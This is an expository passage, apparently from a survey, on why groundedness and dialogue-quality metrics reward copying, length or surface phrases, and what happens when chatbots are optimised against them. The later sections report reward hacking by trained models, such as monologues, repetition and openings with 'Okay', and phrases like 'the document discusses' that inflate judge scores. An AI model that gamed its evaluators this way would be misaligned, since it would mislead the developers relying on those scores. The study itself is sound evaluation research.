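A metric can agree with human ratings for the wrong reason. The table below sorts 100 hypothetical replies by whether the source supports them and whether they copy its wording.

| | Supported | Unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| Copies the source's wording | 45 | 5 |
| Uses other wording | 5 | 45 |

A program that passes every copied reply and fails all the others would be right on 90 of the 100 replies without checking any facts. If each cell held 25 replies, the same program would be right on only 50, no better than guessing. Reply A (copied but unsupported) and Reply B (reworded but supported) belong in the two small cells, where the program is always wrong.

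Durmus and colleagues use the term "spurious correlate" for a feature, such as copying, that correlates with human ratings in the data researchers usually test on, but not in a test set where the feature and the quality vary independently. A metric relies on the feature if its scores on the latter test set still correlate with the feature but no longer correlate with human ratings.

### Length and predictability

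Durmus and colleagues compared three trained metrics of reply quality (USL-H, MAUDE and DialogRPT) with two measures that ignore the conversation, reply length and perplexity. Perplexity measures how unpredictable the wording is to a language model, here GPT-2. DialogRPT was trained on Reddit data to predict feedback such as replies and upvotes.

On Topical-Chat, a combination of perplexity and length correlated with human ratings significantly better than any of the three trained metrics. On PersonaChat it came close to USL-H, the best of them, and on DailyDialog perplexity alone did about as well as USL-H. The table shows how the trained metrics' scores correlated with human ratings, perplexity and length.

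| Dataset | Metric | Human ratings | Perplexity | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonaChat | USL-H | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.51 |
| PersonaChat | MAUDE | 0.30 | 0.37 | -0.09 |
| PersonaChat | DialogRPT | -0.03 | -0.02 | 0.09 |
| Topical-Chat | USL-H | 0.32 | 0.04 | 0.36 |
| Topical-Chat | MAUDE | 0.14 | 0.24 | -0.19 |
| Topical-Chat | DialogRPT | 0.12 | -0.01 | 0.27 |
| DailyDialog | USL-H | 0.09 | 0.05 | -0.21 |
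| DailyDialog | MAUDE | -0.07 | -0.08 | 0.10 |
| DailyDialog | DialogRPT | 0.03 | -0.18 | 0.36 |

On the first two datasets, USL-H correlates with length about as strongly as it does with human ratings. But its correlation with length is negative on DailyDialog, so it can't simply be measuring length. Its scores may depend on something that accompanies length in some datasets, such as unusual words, which raise its specificity score.

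A correlation with length doesn't prove that a metric is faulty. If people prefer longer replies because those replies contain more information, a perfect metric would also score them higher. The more damaging result is that two numbers calculated without using the conversation matched or beat trained metrics on two of the three datasets.

Length is still a strong baseline for detecting false answers. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) examines methods that do this for factual questions without using a source, mostly from signs of a model's uncertainty. For answers from Mistral 7B, one such method, Eigenscore, had a ROC AUC of 0.694, and answer length alone had 0.693. Eigenscore's correlation with length was 0.89. The false answers in these data tended to be longer, so a judge biased towards long answers, like those Yang and colleagues measured, would tend to favour the false ones.

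### Density against trained groundedness metrics

To test groundedness metrics, Durmus and colleagues used replies from Wizard of Wikipedia that people had labeled for whether the source entailed them. They tested USL-H and MNLI+Adv, an entailment classifier trained partly on altered sources.

| Correlation with | USL-H | MNLI+Adv |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| Density | 0.52 | 0.51 |
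| Coverage | 0.47 | 0.45 |

Coverage and density both matched the human labels significantly better than either trained metric did. The result for USL-H is odd because it doesn't normally take the source as input. If Durmus and colleagues ran it that way, it can't have directly measured word overlap with the source. Length may explain its link with density, since a longer copied passage has a higher density.

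They found the same pattern in news summaries with two entailment-based metrics, FactCC and DAE. FactCC's scores had a correlation of 0.36 with human ratings and 0.59 with density. For DAE, the figures were 0.38 and 0.76. Density alone correlated with human ratings about as well as DAE did and significantly better than FactCC did.

A partial correlation estimates how much a metric adds once density is accounted for. With m for the metric, h for the human ratings and d for density, it is

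r(m, h | d) = [r(m, h) − r(m, d) · r(h, d)] / √[(1 − r(m, d)²)(1 − r(h, d)²)]

If density's correlation with the human ratings was also 0.38, DAE's falls to

(0.38 − 0.76 · 0.38) / √[(1 − 0.76²)(1 − 0.38²)] ≈ 0.15

DAE would therefore be of little help in choosing between two summaries that copy equally.

### Ranking systems that copy less

Durmus and colleagues next tested whether the metrics could pick the more faithful of two summarisation systems. They used all pairs from a set of 16 systems, then only pairs of systems that were both faithful (rated above 4.5 out of 5) and less dependent on copying (density below 30). The density limit is loose, since a system with a density just under 30 still copies whole sentences.

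| Metric | All pairs | Faithful systems that copy less |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 56.5% | 26.6% |
| Density | 81.0% | 40.5% |
| FactCC | 78.9% | 38.3% |
| DAE | 80.4% | 37.9% |
| FactCC rebuilt on a newer model (Electra) | 77.9% | 27.7% |
| Same model, trained to ignore density | 85.3% | 59.2% |

Within the smaller group, all but the last metric scored below the 50% that guessing would get. Density itself scored 40.5%, meaning that in most of these pairs the system that copied more was the less faithful one. This helps to explain the low scores, because a metric that follows density ranks those pairs in the wrong order. The human ratings in the group lie within half a point of each other, so some pairs may be close to ties, but a developer choosing between good modern systems faces the same kind of comparison.

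The last row comes from adversarial training. The model turns the article and summary into an internal representation, which one component uses to predict faithfulness and another uses to predict density. Training improves both components, but it changes the representation in a way that helps the first and hinders the second. In effect, the representation learns to minimise

faithfulness error − λ · density error

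where λ rises gradually from 0 to 1. This reduced the metric's correlation with density to 0.28. Accuracy on all pairs improved as well, so the model lost nothing by relying less on copying. Even so, 59.2% is only nine points better than guessing.

### The BEGIN benchmark

*Evaluating Attribution in Dialogue Systems* (Dziri, Rashkin and colleagues, 2021) introduced BEGIN, a benchmark for testing groundedness metrics on dialogue. The full benchmark has 12,288 replies from four systems, each trained separately on Wizard of Wikipedia, CMU-DoG (conversations about films) and Topical-Chat. One of the four is the system that Rashkin and colleagues steered with control codes.

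Three annotators gave each reply one of three labels, and the majority decided. The table shows how the museum replies would fit.

| Label | Share of replies | Museum example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully attributable (the source supports everything) | 23.5% | Reply B |
| Not attributable (something lacks support) | 70.1% | Reply A |
| Generic (too vague to convey information) | 6.4% | Reply C, perhaps |

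Reply C is a borderline case. "I'm not sure" is generic, but the instructions treated personal opinions as unsupported information, and "a lovely place" could count as one. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.7, so the annotators agreed fairly well. In a pilot, the researchers also tried to separate contradictions, inventions and off-topic remarks, but found the boundaries too hard to define.

The metrics tested were word-overlap scores, similarity scores based on language models, Q² and several entailment classifiers. The best classifier had an average F1 of 46 out of 100 across the three labels. A program that called every reply "not attributable" would average 27, with an F1 of about 82 on that label and 0 on the other two.

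The general entailment classifiers did worse, with F1 scores between 26 and 36, but the scoring penalised some correct labels. Dziri and colleagues counted "neutral" as "generic" and only "contradiction" as "not attributable". An invented fact is usually neutral, so a classifier that correctly labelled it "neutral" was marked wrong.

### Copied errors and supported paraphrases

Dziri and colleagues then divided the replies into low, medium and high density. Every metric that produces a numerical score rated unsupported high-density replies higher on average than supported low-density ones. This is the problem in the museum example on a large scale, with replies like A ranked above replies like B.

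Q² was a partial exception. It still clearly separated supported from unsupported low-density replies, and did so much better than the other scores. This is probably partly because it compares answers to specific questions and can accept different wording. But generic replies got about the same Q² scores as unsupported ones.

The median overlap and similarity scores were also lower for generic replies than for unsupported ones. A developer who filtered replies by one of these scores would tend to discard "I don't know about that" before an invented fact.

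The entailment classifiers showed the same dependence on copying. When replies took their wording from the source, the classifiers were much better at recognising supported ones and usually worse at recognising unsupported ones.

### Where the shortcut comes from

The test conversations are part of the cause. According to earlier analyses that Dziri and colleagues cite, more than 60% of the human replies in these three collections are not fully supported by the source. Systems trained on those replies also add unsupported remarks in their own words, while the safest way for an older system to stay grounded was to copy. Most replies therefore fall into the two large cells of the table at the start of this section. Researchers who choose the metric with the highest correlation on such data may choose the one that best detects copying.

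Artificial training data can strengthen the effect. Dziri and colleagues built 8,000 examples for their classifiers and tried to make the unsupported ones difficult. They swapped the subject and object of a source sentence, or changed its verbs or names, and had GPT-2 write a reply from the altered version. They also negated human replies and replaced adjectives with their opposites. These methods produce many unsupported replies that resemble the source, like Reply A.

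The supported examples are human replies that have no first-person pronouns and share at least 25% of their words with the source. That rule removes a lot of chat, but also good paraphrases. Reply B shares two of its nine words with the museum sentence, or 22%, so the rule would exclude it. A classifier trained on these examples is therefore trained on many copied errors but very few supported replies in new words.

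FactCC's training examples have a similar limitation. They are altered sentences from the article, so even the consistent ones may stay close to the article's wording.

### Current models on BEGIN

All the metrics in the original BEGIN tests are now old. *VISTA* (Lewis, Perrault and colleagues, 2025) tested newer models on 500 BEGIN replies. Its method uses the conversation history to extract claims from a reply, then checks each claim against the source and the claims already accepted from earlier turns. The paper compares this method with FActScore, an older claim-by-claim method, and with a plain LLM judge. The table gives the percentage of replies each method correctly classified as supported or unsupported.

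| Model | VISTA | FActScore | Plain judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 87.2 | 71.0 | 70.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 84.6 | 59.8 | 70.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 77.4 | 53.0 | 79.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 72.0 | 53.8 | 57.4 |

This task is easier than the original three-label task, so these figures aren't comparable with the F1 of 46. Still, the prompt can matter more than the model, since DeepSeek-V3 with VISTA did far better than GPT-5 as a plain judge.

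Splitting the reply into claims explains only part of VISTA's advantage, because its prompts also include worked examples, which the plain judge didn't have. When Lewis and colleagues removed the examples in a test on *FaithDial*, DeepSeek-V3's accuracy fell from 81.7% to 70.2%. Removing the history from the claim-extraction step instead lowered it to 77.2%. They didn't break down the BEGIN results by density, so it's unclear whether the remaining errors are concentrated in paraphrases.

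Errors in the labels limit what such tests can show. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) had several LLMs relabel 160 BEGIN replies, and two of the researchers reviewed every case where the LLMs disagreed with the original label. The two judged 21.2% of the original labels to be wrong. For example, the reply "She is the nominee in 2016" was labeled "unsupported", although the source described Hillary Clinton as the Democratic nominee for president in 2016.

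Across BEGIN and three other datasets, correcting the labels raised GPT-4's ROC AUC from 0.81 to 0.93. The score of DeBERTa, a smaller model trained on the original labels, fell from 0.84 to 0.80. Some of the apparent errors of LLM judges are therefore clearly errors in the labels. However, the correction favours LLMs somewhat, because the researchers didn't check labels that the LLMs agreed with, so any mistakes shared by the LLMs and the original labels remained in the data.

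Lewis and colleagues also had people relabel 227 replies from BEGIN and three other datasets. These annotators disagreed with 26.4% of the original labels. In 86.7% of those disagreements, they rejected a reply that the original annotators had accepted, the opposite of what happened in the Clinton example. They worked claim by claim, which may have made them stricter.

If 21% of BEGIN's labels are wrong, a perfect judge would match only about 79% of them. GPT-5's 87.2% is higher, so the samples probably differ, or the two teams define support differently. Small differences between judges with scores this high are weak evidence of which one is better.

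### Paraphrase and newer checkers

More direct evidence on paraphrase comes from summaries and short claims. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, built a checker from a small entailment model and compared it with LLM judges. On answers that stayed close to their sources, the checker found 92.7% of the errors annotators had marked, while an LLM judge found 91.5% and raised more false alarms.

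On 200 pairs of more freely worded summaries, the checker flagged 96% of the false ones but also 92% of the correct ones, for a balanced accuracy of 52%, barely better than guessing. Kumar and colleagues explain that the entailment model treats a paraphrase as unsupported. On LLM-AggreFact, a collection of claims drawn largely from LLM output, the checker reached 62%, while three LLM judges with access to the source reached 78% to 80%. At least some small classifiers therefore still mistake paraphrase for error, though LLM judges handle it much better.

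Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, looked for shortcuts more generally. They trained a simple classifier to predict human labels from surface features such as word overlap, then called summaries "easy" if the classifier was confidently right and "hard" if it was confidently wrong. All six metrics they tested, including MiniCheck and a GPT-4o-mini judge, did worse on the hard summaries. QuestEval and an entailment metric from *SummaC* dropped the most.

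This is good evidence that surface features still make many test items easy, but it probably exaggerates the metrics' weakness on the hard items. If an annotator mislabels an obvious case, a confident classifier will appear to be wrong about it. Label errors therefore tend to end up in the hard group, where even a perfect metric would lose points because of them.

A test can avoid this problem by rewriting a text without changing its meaning and comparing the metric's scores before and after. Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025), in *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, had GPT-4o rewrite summaries of stories, legal judgments and scientific papers. AlignScore gave much lower scores to paraphrased legal summaries. MiniCheck's scores hardly moved, except when the rewrite expressed the same fact with a negation, such as "did not fail" for "passed". A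 stable score can still be wrong, and the researchers had no human labels to compare with, but a large drop when the meaning hasn't changed is clearly a fault.

### Longer sources

BEGIN also suggests that metrics work less well with longer sources. The average source had 27 words in Wizard of Wikipedia, 215 in CMU-DoG and 271 in Topical-Chat. The similarity scores and Q² were highest for Wizard of Wikipedia, regardless of how the replies were labelled. In the other two collections, supported replies scored almost the same as unsupported ones. One entailment classifier's F1 on supported replies was 10 points lower for Topical-Chat than for Wizard of Wikipedia.

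For word-level F1, simple arithmetic explains much of the drop. If a reply of |r| words shares m of them with a source of |s| words, then

F1 = 2m / (|r| + |s|)

An exact copy of the 13-word museum sentence would score 26/40 = 0.65 if the sentence were part of a 27-word source, but only 26/284 = 0.09 if it were part of a 271-word source, even though the reply is perfectly grounded in both cases.

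That doesn't explain the drop for Q² or the classifiers. A longer source has more places to find a wrong answer or miss the right one, but BEGIN can't isolate the effect of length because its three collections also differ in subject and style.

Kumar and colleagues varied the source's length more directly by adding irrelevant documents. Adding up to ten documents lowered the share of errors their LLM judge found by 2 to 5 percentage points. In another test, they gave the judge only the three source sentences closest to each claim, about 11% of the text. It found 90.8% of the errors, compared with 92.7% for the full source, but raised slightly more false alarms. Finding the right evidence seems to matter more than the length of the source.

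Choosing too little evidence causes other errors. Mujahid and colleagues retrieved the source sentences most similar to each summary sentence, then added neighbouring sentences. For legal summaries, AlignScore's average rose from 0.36 with no neighbours to 0.64 with two on each side. The summaries were the same, so much of a low score may come from how the checker splits the source.

These sources are still short by current standards. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) finds that open models that answer questions well from 32,000 tokens of text can lose 10 to 30 points of accuracy at 128,000. A model used as a judge may have similar trouble, since it also has to find the relevant evidence, but the paper tested only answering.

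### When a judge relies on what it already knows

LLM judges depend less on copied wording, but they can do well on most test sets without relying on the source. Supported statements in these sets are also true, so a judge can draw on what it learned in training instead.

Ramprasad and Wallace separated truth from support using Wikipedia claims and articles that other researchers had altered to make false claims look correct. They compared a false summary that the altered article supported with a true summary that it didn't. GPT-4o-mini should always have scored the false summary higher, but it scored the true one higher in 3.1% of cases. With the original articles, it scored the unsupported summary higher in only 0.2% of cases. The average score gap between supported and unsupported summaries was also smaller with the altered articles.

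Errors of this kind also occur when the source is accurate. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) tested how well LLMs locate unsupported statements in more than 1,000 examples. The models had difficulty with statements that were true but absent from the source, like the earlier remark that Richard Nixon resigned in 1974. They also flagged details that the generated text left out, even though the prompt instructed them to check only what it stated.

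For a museum chatbot, this matters most when the source has changed. Suppose the museum moves again in 2026 and updates its page, but the chatbot still replies, "It has been at its current site since 1974." A judge that learned the old date in training might accept the reply. Developers can test for this by changing dates and names in some sources and checking whether the judge's verdicts change too.

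## What happens when a metric becomes the target

A flawed metric can still match human judgments well on ordinary replies, because its flaws inflate the scores of only a few of them. Once a developer uses the metric to select replies or train a chatbot, replies with inflated scores become more common.

### A metric is also a model of the task

Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *On the Limitations of Reference-Free Evaluations of Generated Text*, argue that this problem is built into reference-free metrics. A system that generates text scores possible outputs for a given input and searches for the one with the highest score. A reference-free metric also scores outputs for a given input, so a developer can search with it in the same way:

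r* = arg max F(h, s, r), over all possible replies r

The reply r* has the best possible score by definition. Such a reply is harder to find with a reference-based metric because a system doesn't have the reference when it writes.

Nobody can score every possible text, so Deutsch and colleagues used three shortcuts on two translation metrics and QuestEval:

- Prism-src scores a translation by its probability under a translation model, so they had that model write the translation.
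- COMET-QE predicts human ratings of translations. They had another system draft several translations and kept the one with the highest score.
- For QuestEval, they built a summary by repeatedly adding the source sentence that raised the score most.

In every test, the search beat all the existing systems on the metric it targeted. For German to English, the best COMET-QE score rose from 0.347 to 0.478. But the results often scored average or worse on reference-based metrics, and on one dataset the summaries optimized for QuestEval were among the worst. One German sentence says that a man isn't ill but has a bad hangover. The word for "hangover" can also mean "cat", and the translation chosen for its Prism-src score says that he has "only one powerful cat". That translation scored -0.4, which is better than the correct human translation's -1.6.

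Deutsch and colleagues also argue that a metric gives higher scores to systems that resemble it. They used the output of each search as a reference and measured how similar other systems' outputs were to it. This similarity correlated with the systems' scores on the metric at 0.95 for Prism-src, 0.92 for COMET-QE and 0.88 for QuestEval. A system that writes something better than the search output could therefore lose points for being different. Nearly all the summarisation systems scored higher on QuestEval than the human summaries did.

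These correlations are weaker evidence of bias than they seem, since good outputs may resemble each other because they are good. An earlier study by Agrawal and colleagues found no sign that Prism-src overrated systems that resembled it. Deutsch and colleagues reply that the bias can exist without having harmed those rankings. They had no human ratings of the outputs they optimised, and they didn't test dialogue.

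*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) supports the claim about resemblance more directly. It compared how each LLM judge ranks its own medical answers with how other judges rank the same answers. Every judge ranked its own answers higher than the others did and favoured answers from its model family by about the same amount. Removing the grading rubric didn't weaken the effect, and revealing which model wrote each answer changed it by only about 8%.

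### When optimisation does harm

The argument that a metric can act as a generator applies even to a perfect metric, but optimizing for a perfect metric would do no harm because the top-scoring reply would also be the best one. With an imperfect metric, the harm depends on the metric's errors and on how hard the system searches for high scores.

Suppose 1% of a chatbot's drafts contain some phrase that wrongly earns the top score. If the chatbot writes one draft per question, the flaw affects 1% of replies. If it writes 100 independent drafts and sends the one with the highest score, the chance that at least one contains the phrase is

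1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

so the flaw now affects most replies, although the metric hasn't changed.

In *Adding Chocolate to Mint*, Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) compared a mild and a strong form of optimising translations for a metric. In the mild form, they used a metric to choose training examples. When they used CometKiwi, a reference-free metric, the trained model improved on all nine metrics they checked. In the strong form, they had a different model write 20 drafts of each translation and used a metric to pick one. Picking with COMET raised the COMET score from 87.2 to 88.4 but lowered chrF, a measure of overlap with a human translation, from 43.2 to 39.8.

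COMET normally needs a reference, and here the other drafts served as references. Reference-based metrics can therefore become targets too, although less directly, which weakens the case for singling out reference-free metrics. For groundedness, a reference would add little, because the test is whether the source supports the reply. Deutsch and colleagues accept this and recommend using reference-free scores to understand a system's behaviour, but not maximising them.

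### Does access to the source solve the problem?

Giving a metric more context removes some easy ways to raise its score. *Echo-N1* (2025) trained a scorer to recognise humanlike replies without using the conversation. The scorer did reasonably well when tested on its own, but a chatbot trained on its scores learned to sound natural while ignoring logical consistency.

A metric that uses the source still depends only on the source and the reply, so the search described above still works. For example, QuestEval uses the source, and a simple search found summaries that scored highly on it but were poor by other measures. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of an evasive answer that would score well on groundedness. The answer summarises a report on wind energy by saying that wind energy is renewable and clean, with "some challenges too". The source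 supports this, but the user had asked for the key advantages and disadvantages.

*The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (2025) reports that disqualifying such answers lowered scores by 1% to 5% in the first version of *FACTS Grounding*. The judges in that version also had the source, yet models rated their own outputs 3.23% higher on average.

Judges that can see the source also make plain mistakes. Cheng and colleagues tested the updated benchmark's judges on 320 human-labeled answers. Their figures imply that 68 of the answers were ungrounded, and that Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 35 of them and GPT-5 accepted 22. A chatbot trained on either judge's verdicts would learn from many ungrounded replies that had earned full marks.

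### Simple attacks on dialogue metrics

In a 2023 competition for AI-written teacher replies, adding "teacher:" to the start of a reply raised its score on DialogRPT. Vasselli, Nohejl and Watanabe (2025), in *Measuring the Robustness of Reference-Free Dialogue Evaluation Systems*, tested whether other metrics have similar weaknesses. They made up to 20 altered replies for each conversation, using four kinds of attack:

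- a speaker tag before the human reply, as in "agent: It has been at its current site since 1974"
- a fixed reply, such as "I don't know, what do you think?"
- the human reply with its grammar damaged, for instance by reversing the words
- repeated context, such as copying the previous turn

The study used 100 conversations from DailyDialog, which provides no source text, and 60 from Topical-Chat, where each reply comes with a fact. The metrics were DialogRPT, UniEval (a trained model that answers yes-or-no questions about a reply) and four LLM judges. The study also compared each judge's written grade with the probability-weighted grade that G-Eval uses.

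DialogRPT's correlation with overall human ratings was only 0.02 on DailyDialog and 0.18 on Topical-Chat, so the researchers left it out of the attack tests. The table shows the other metrics' agreement with people (Kendall's tau) and the average success rate across the four kinds of attack. An attack succeeds if the metric scores the altered reply higher than the human one, and ties also appear to count as successes.

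| Metric | Agreement, no source | Agreement, with source | Attacks, no source | Attacks, with source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniEval | 0.35 | 0.49 | 23% | 1% |
| Llama 2, written grade | 0.42 | 0.45 | 23% | 10% |
| Llama 2, weighted | 0.39 | 0.46 | 15% | 9% |
| Mixtral, written grade | 0.51 | 0.44 | 23% | 6% |
| Mixtral, weighted | 0.49 | 0.45 | 17% | 3% |
| GPT-3.5, written grade | 0.51 | 0.47 | 17% | 14% |
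| GPT-3.5, weighted | 0.49 | 0.47 | 12% | 3% |
| GPT-4o, written grade | 0.56 | 0.62 | 10% | 1% |
| GPT-4o, weighted | 0.53 | 0.59 | 3% | 1% |

A metric's agreement with people doesn't reliably predict its robustness to attack. On DailyDialog, GPT-4o's written grades agree with people slightly better than its weighted grades do, but attacks on the written grades succeed about three times as often. Mixtral's written grades agree with people much better than UniEval's scores do, yet the two are equally easy to attack. However, GPT-4o did best on both agreement and robustness, so a stronger judge can improve both.

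Most of GPT-4o's extra failures come from speaker tags, which succeeded 27% of the time with written grades and 3% with weighted ones. Many of these are probably ties, and it is a minor fault to score a good reply the same with or without "agent:" in front. UniEval's main weakness, repeated context, is more serious. It succeeded 76% of the time on DailyDialog, so a chatbot that answered the museum visitor by repeating "How long has it been in this building?" might score well. Vasselli and colleagues point out that metrics often learn relevance from random replies, which makes a repeated turn look highly relevant by comparison.

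Every metric did better on the conversations with a source, but the source may not be the reason. Human replies in those conversations averaged 23 tokens, compared with 8 in DailyDialog, and longer replies may be easier to tell apart from a copied or fixed reply. UniEval's training data also came from Topical-Chat. Even with a source, repeating the context succeeded against GPT-3.5's written grades 40% of the time on Topical-Chat.

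### Raising a groundedness score without correcting the facts

Ramprasad and Wallace ran a similar test on groundedness metrics for summaries, first comparing them with their classifier based on surface features. On summaries of documents, the classifier did about as well as QuestEval, UniEval and an entailment metric from *SummaC*. On summaries of dialogues, it beat all three, but AlignScore, MiniCheck and a GPT-based judge did better than it did.

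This doesn't prove that the weaker metrics rely on those features. For a more direct test, the researchers compared summaries that people had found inconsistent with versions in which people had corrected the facts. The corrections raised scores most on AlignScore, MiniCheck and the GPT-based judge, while QuestEval's average didn't change.

Adding an irrelevant sentence from the source while leaving the errors in place raised the score on most metrics about as much as correcting the errors did, or more. With MiniCheck and the GPT-based judge, the added sentence raised the score less than the corrections did.

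Some of this happens because metrics average over claims. If one of a reply's three claims is false, the share of supported claims is 0.67. Adding seven supported claims raises it to 0.90 without removing the false one, even if the metric judges every claim correctly. A chatbot trained on such a score could therefore learn to add safe facts to its replies. Requiring support for every claim prevents this.

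Ramprasad and Wallace looked for word pairs that were common in high-scoring summaries and built the phrase "the document discusses" from them. They also wrote sentences stating that the summary agrees with the document. Adding either kind of text to a summary raised its scores on several trained metrics by 0.10 to 0.15, about as much as correcting its factual errors did. Averaging doesn't explain this increase, because the added text contained no facts from the source.

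In one selected example, AlignScore gave a claim about the release of the PlayStation 4 a score of 0.33. Adding a sentence stating that the summary entailed the information in the document raised the score to 0.76. MiniCheck gave the unfinished phrase "The document discusses", with no other text, a score of 0.98. The gains from adding such phrases were often larger than those from replacing a small summarisation model with a much stronger one. The added phrases affected the GPT-based judge less, so it would be the safer choice here, despite its tendency to rely on knowledge from its training.

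### Training a chatbot on a judge's score

Researchers devised the attacks above, but in reinforcement learning the model finds its own. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to predict what a person would say next in DailyDialog conversations. For each of the 76,052 training examples, the model wrote 16 replies. A judge compared each one with the real reply, giving up to one point for similar meaning and one for including the same information. Training then made the higher-scoring replies more likely.

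The judge's average score rose to about 1.4 out of 2, or about 1.8 when the model reasoned in writing before replying, but the replies got worse. The models wrote long monologues, kept repeating details back to the other speaker, asked unnecessary questions, copied recent turns and offered several possible replies in brackets. The researchers tried filters and a reward for suitable length, but the models learned other ways to inflate the score.

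Giving this judge the human reply as a reference didn't prevent the problem either. The same tricks worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, which was too expensive to use for training. A stronger judge might therefore have delayed the decline, but the researchers didn't train a model against one.

The researchers had already dropped intent and style, the criteria on which Claude's judgments correlated weakly with people's (0.34 and 0.35). The model learned to exploit the two criteria they kept, where the correlations were above 0.5.

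The judge used in training was another copy of the same small Qwen model. The researchers chose it because its scores also had correlations above 0.5 with Claude's. That is weak support, because two correlations of 0.5 don't guarantee a positive correlation between the judge and people. With a for the correlation between people and Claude, and b for the one between Claude and Qwen, the correlation between people and Qwen lies in the range

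ab ± √[(1 − a²)(1 − b²)] = 0.25 ± 0.75

or anywhere from -0.5 to 1.

The alternative was to train the model to give the real human reply a high probability. Without written reasoning, this is ordinary training on human dialogue. With written reasoning z, the researchers used the average log-probability of the human reply y after different pieces of reasoning:

log p(y | h) ≥ E[log p(y | h, z)]

The researchers want to increase the left-hand side. The right-hand side is never larger, so increasing it raises a lower bound on the left. Reasoning earns a reward only if it makes the real reply more probable, and no judge is involved.

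Two people then compared 100 replies from each model with the real ones, without knowing which was which.

| Training | Log-probability of the human reply | Win rate against the human reply |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | -3.56 | 36.50% |
| Judge's score, no reasoning | -4.4 | 0% |
| Judge's score, with reasoning | -10.2 | 0% |
| Human replies, no reasoning | -1.72 | 47.25% |
| Human replies, with reasoning | -1.24 | 49.75% |

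The first column favours the last two methods because they were trained on that measure or a similar one. The win rates are a fairer test, and the models trained on the judge's score won no comparisons. The difference between 47.25% and 49.75% is too small to mean much with 100 samples.

Imitating people works when the goal is to sound like them, but it can be the wrong target for other goals, such as groundedness. In Wizard of Wikipedia, for example, most of the human replies contain something the source doesn't support, so a model that predicted them perfectly would often give ungrounded replies.

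The problem also occurs with larger models and with scores learned from experts. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model to write a counsellor's replies. The score came from a reward model trained on psychologists' choices to predict which of two replies they would prefer. This score kept rising during training, but results on MindEval, a separate benchmark of mental health conversations, peaked at 3.69 and then fell to 3.39. The share of replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost zero to about 60%.

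### Checking with a metric the system hasn't trained on

The fall on MindEval shows why a developer should keep one metric out of training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes doing this with a stronger judge from another model family, which grades the same replies as the training judge every 20 training steps. A growing gap between their scores suggests that the model is learning what the training judge favors, while a constant gap may only mean that one judge is stricter.

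The second judge also needs checking. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 as judges, and counts a criterion as met only if all three agree that it is. Measured against human grades in medicine and science, the three models had F1 scores of 79 to 81 out of 100, similar to the agreement between people on related tests.

A held-out metric is less useful if it shares the target's flaws. When Pombal and colleagues picked translations with COMET, scores from several other trained metrics also rose, while word-overlap scores fell. Picking with BLEURT, a different trained metric, distorted the relation between COMET and chrF in a similar way, but less strongly. They found the same kind of distortion when they compared COMET with human scores. LLM judges were also affected: picking with the judge Prometheus 2 raised that judge's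 score from 3.54 to 4.06 and another judge's score slightly, but lowered the COMET score.

### Combining unlike metrics

The natural response is to use several metrics that work in different ways. Pombal and colleagues trained a model to predict the target metric's score from many other metrics, using only translations from systems that hadn't optimised for the target. When a system had optimised for it, they replaced the inflated score with the predicted one. Their method ranked translations and systems more accurately than leading metrics did for most language pairs, but they haven't tested it on dialogue.

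A simpler approach is to use one metric to select outputs and others to evaluate them. *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation* (2025) selected translations with a reference-free metric, then evaluated them with five reference-based metrics and, for one language pair, human ratings.

Adding more LLM judges may help less because the judges are similar. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) found that a majority vote of three judges sometimes improved groundedness checks, but o3-mini-high alone did better on one set of answers. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites evidence that judges favour models that behave like them, so judges from different companies may still share a bias.

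### Adversarial test sets

A program can generate the attacks of Vasselli and colleagues for any dialogue dataset, so testing a metric against them takes little effort. The results can rule out a metric before training starts, but they can't show that it is safe, because training may produce an attack that the test didn't include.

Baldo and colleagues tested what happens when developers fix the flaws they know about. They collected examples of the tricks their counselling model had learned and added about 15,000 comparisons to the reward model's training data. When they trained the counsellor again with the improved reward model, its MindEval score still fell, mostly through different tricks. The old and new reward models scored 78.5% and 78.6% on the usual accuracy test, so the test did not predict this decline.

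Their own method keeps updating the test during training. Every five steps, an LLM reads 32 recent replies with their scores and looks for bad habits that the reward model seems to encourage. It can add one new penalty to a list each time, and a judge checks every reply against the list. The reward becomes

reward = reward model's score − 0.5 · number of penalties that apply

With this method, the MindEval score peaked at 3.92 and ended at 3.84. Without it, the score peaked at 3.69 and ended at 3.39. The method also helped when the model trained on several turns of conversation with a simulated patient. That training alone didn't prevent the decline. But the method can penalise a habit only after it has appeared in several replies, and the judge that applies the penalties could become a target too.

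### Human spot checks

People can catch severe failures by reading a small sample of replies. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, two annotators and 100 replies per model were enough to reveal the failures of the models trained on the judge's score. If a fault affects 60% of replies, a random sample of five has a 99% chance of containing at least one example. If it affects 1%, a random sample of 100 still has a 37% chance of containing no examples. Developers can improve their chances by also reading the highest-scoring replies, where a flaw in the metric is most likely to show.

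They also need to read replies side by side. Starting a counsellor's reply with "Okay" is a fault only when most replies start that way, so someone who rates replies one at a time has no reason to mark it down.
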